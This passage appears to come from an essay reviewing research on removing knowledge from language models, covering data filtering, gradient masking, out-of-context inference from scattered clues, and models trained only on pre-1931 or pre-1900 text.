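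The result depends on how the researchers defined medicine. Their definition included human physiology, virology, immunology, neurology and medical genetics, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. The target therefore included the parts of biology most entangled with medicine. The experiment shows that a developer can remove medicine, so defined, and keep most of the rest of biology, but not that a developer could remove clinical medicine and keep immunology.

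*Beyond Data Filtering* better measures how much removing a subject harms its neighbors. The researchers removed every article labeled as biology from English Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. It predicted articles on culture, geography and history better than an ordinary model did, because all its training was on subjects other than biology. But it predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment worse, even though they were all still in its training data.

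This model had not undergone unlearning, so the loss must come from the absence of biology from its training data. Some of the loss may reflect inferential ties, since a reader who doesn't know what a cell is will struggle with an article on cancer. Some may only reflect less practice with shared vocabulary such as "enzyme". Either way, it shows that a clean removal can harm neighboring knowledge, a question the unlearning experiments left open.

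That paper is mainly about selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary how far biology was separated from other subjects. Here the technique removes biology. The model learns the subject mainly in a few reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end of training.

This worked slightly better than filtering. For any given loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the masked model lost more biology than the filtered ones, probably because some of the biology in a medical article ended up in the reserved weights and was removed with them, while the medicine stayed. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general knowledge. It also gives a developer two models from one training run, one with biology and one without.

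O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on larger models and on biology that worries safety researchers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. A weaker filter had a classifier recheck some of those documents. The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

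Filters like these discard a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it. Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this with their tiger example. The finding suggests that the models lacked particular facts but had most of the concepts needed to understand them. In these studies, filtered models also resisted later retraining on the missing subject much better than unlearned models did.

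### Scraps that slip through

A model may learn more than expected from the little text a filter misses. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on pages that were supposed to be in English, but some contained a phrase or sentence in French. Rathi and Radford recount that the model learned enough from these fragments to produce basic French.

The model learned French from text in its training data that a filter for whole documents wouldn't have caught. It didn't reconstruct the language, because nobody could work out French from English. The case makes it harder to interpret a filtered model that knows about material meant to be removed, since its knowledge may come from a few sentences the filter missed.

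Rathi and Radford tested how much such errors matter by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. A small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably when there were few to begin with, but made little difference when there were already many. Filtering got more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they worry that this trend could reverse, because a far larger model might learn a whole skill from a handful of examples that the filter missed.

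Selective gradient masking works better when some text is missed. In another experiment from *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed their ability in Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed in Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. The unlabeled stories had mostly changed the weights that already handled Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

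### Clues scattered over many documents

A filter could remove every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can combine such evidence during training. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction from each of these cities to other cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometers from Sydney.

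A city at a known distance from Sydney must lie on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city narrows the location to at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance normally shows which is right. The researchers made the task harder by adding errors to the distances and using only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, but the model saw about 5,000 statements for each hidden city.

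After this training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France, and name foods people commonly eat there. The training statements contained none of this, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. It was right more often than it would have been if it had learned the five possible answers but mixed up which name went with which city.

The model apparently made the inference during training rather than when it answered. A GPT-3.5 that hadn't been trained on the statements essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt and didn't let it reason step by step. This makes such inferences hard to detect, because the reasoning never appears as text.

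The new knowledge was also patchy. The model estimated distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometers, but it did worse on cities close to the hidden one. If it had fully learned that City 50337 is Paris, it should be able to estimate the distance to Brussels. With many edited facts, models likewise infer some consequences but not others.

Treutlein and colleagues found similar inferences in other tasks. Models trained on the results of single coin flips learned how biased each coin was. Models trained on pairs of numbers learned the function connecting them, such as dividing by three and rounding down, and could often write it as code, though they failed on some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both.

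Two features of the experiment made the inference easier than it would be after a real filter. The model already had the concept PARIS and extensive knowledge of the city, so it only had to attach a new name to it. The name "City 50337" also marked every clue as being about the same place. Token removal leaves no such label, because the same marker replaces "measles", "insulin" and every other medical word.

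*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a different kind of inference, from behavior to its explanation. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which it seemed to have answered like one of the chatbots, and asked the model its name.

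GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, but it and a smaller model mostly failed with the other two. GPT-4o was even less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing answers with many words that began with vowels than before. This is probably because German is easier to notice than a surplus of initial vowels. A model with relevant knowledge in its weights won't necessarily use it, even when shown the evidence.

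A newer model has recovered a fact that was missing from the public record. Widely used American elliptic-curve cryptography standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had traced these numbers to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. The model had to rely on indirect evidence, much as a filtered model would, although nobody had filtered this fact out.

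### Models that have read only old text

Training data can also be filtered by date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to act as if the date were earlier doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so several groups have trained models on old text alone.

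*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") (Zhang, 2026) describes the attempt closest to Hassabis's proposal. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it the puzzles that led to modern physics. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped lead to general relativity.

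The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets of energy. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to program, although its training texts predate digital computers. They gave it a few Python programs as examples and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only the simplest problems, with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a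 minus.

That single character suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse a procedure, an idea common in mathematics long before 1931. The prompt supplied the programming language. Levine and colleagues report that their models improve at this slowly but steadily with size.

A model can also be asked about a modern concept for which it has no counterpart. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung" (an overgrown one). Like the answer that a cold is a lack of heat, this explanation is a substitute built from concepts the model has. The analogy is imaginative, but nothing useful about computers follows from it.

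Filtering training data by date can still let later facts through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Archives often give a wrong date for a text, and later editions may add an introduction. Modern software for turning scanned pages into text can also insert present-day facts, so talkie's developers used older software, according to *Time Machine Experiments*. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) wrote a test covering 2,344 historical events to check whether their model's knowledge ended in 1913.

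Leaks would make a model look better at discovery than it is, so they can't explain the failures, but the models' limited ability can. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Current models are far stronger. In May 2026, according to Zhang, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature.

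Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that making models stronger wouldn't be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which draws a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's premises could plausibly deduce the rest of general relativity. But nothing known in 1911 implied those premises, and there was too little data to find them by induction. Finding them required abduction, and Zahavy argues that language models lack any mechanism for it.

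The historical point seems right, and it matters for removal. Unlike the position of City 50337, which follows from the distances, general relativity doesn't follow from what physicists knew in 1911. The claim that language models can't make the jump is much less well supported. Zahavy offers it as a position, and the models that have failed so far were weak enough that they could have failed for ordinary reasons.

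Plenty of data doesn't guarantee success either. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law that the force between two bodies is

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The model did learn something, Zhang reports, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. A model can apparently learn from the consequences of a principle without finding the principle.

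Filtered modern text would also contain clues that old text lacks, because a discovery changes how people write about many other subjects. If a developer removed every document about general relativity from a modern collection, it would still contain engineers' notes on correcting the clocks of navigation satellites and news stories about black holes. A model trained on that collection would have far more to go on than Einstein did, so it could probably reconstruct more than the failures of models trained on old text suggest.

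### Why the results differ

The amount of remaining evidence makes a very large difference. Suppose a model starts with odds of one to a million on some hypothesis, and reads $n$ independent clues that each favor it slightly, by a factor of 1.1. The odds become

$$10^{-6} \times 1.1^{\,n}.$$

The hypothesis has a probability of about 1.4 percent after 100 clues and 99.5 percent after 200. These numbers are invented, and real clues and models are less orderly, but they show why a filter that misses some evidence may work while one that misses twice as much may fail. The 5,000 statements about each hidden city were far more than enough.

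The calculation also assumes that the model already has the hypothesis, because clues can't raise a probability that starts at zero. GPT-3.5 had the concept PARIS before it saw any clues, but Machina Mirabilis had no theory of curved space for the evidence to support.

Removing a whole field usually removes the evidence along with the conclusions. A fact about Ben's father may follow from facts about his mother and sister, so deleting it alone achieves little. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, they took out symptoms, diseases and treatments together, and with them most of the short derivations. General biology remained, from which a doctor might recover some principles of medicine but very few of its particulars. This favors the separability view, though the removal was effective partly because it was so broad.

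Filtering out medicine became more effective as models grew, while inference from scattered clues improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These findings are compatible because the slowdown from filtering is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than ordinary ones. For dangerous knowledge, the filtered model's absolute ability matters more than its gap from an ordinary model.

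Reasoning ability is the factor these experiments test least. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train theirs to hold a conversation, let alone to reason at length. The successful inferences came from stronger models, which had been trained on nearly everything about the surrounding field. None of these studies combines a thorough filter with a model that reasons as well as the best current ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the knowledge that is derivable in principle such a model could derive in practice.

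Recovering a fact is also different from recovering a concept. In the clear successes, the model already had every concept in the answer and lacked only the connection between them. When a model lacked a concept and nobody described it in the prompt, it usually produced a substitute like the overgrown lung. Both atomists and molecularists would expect facts to be easier to recover than concepts, and a holist can describe the substitutes as concepts with very different neighbors. This is mixed news for developers, because missing concepts are harder to recover, but most dangerous knowledge consists of facts and skills that use ordinary scientific concepts.
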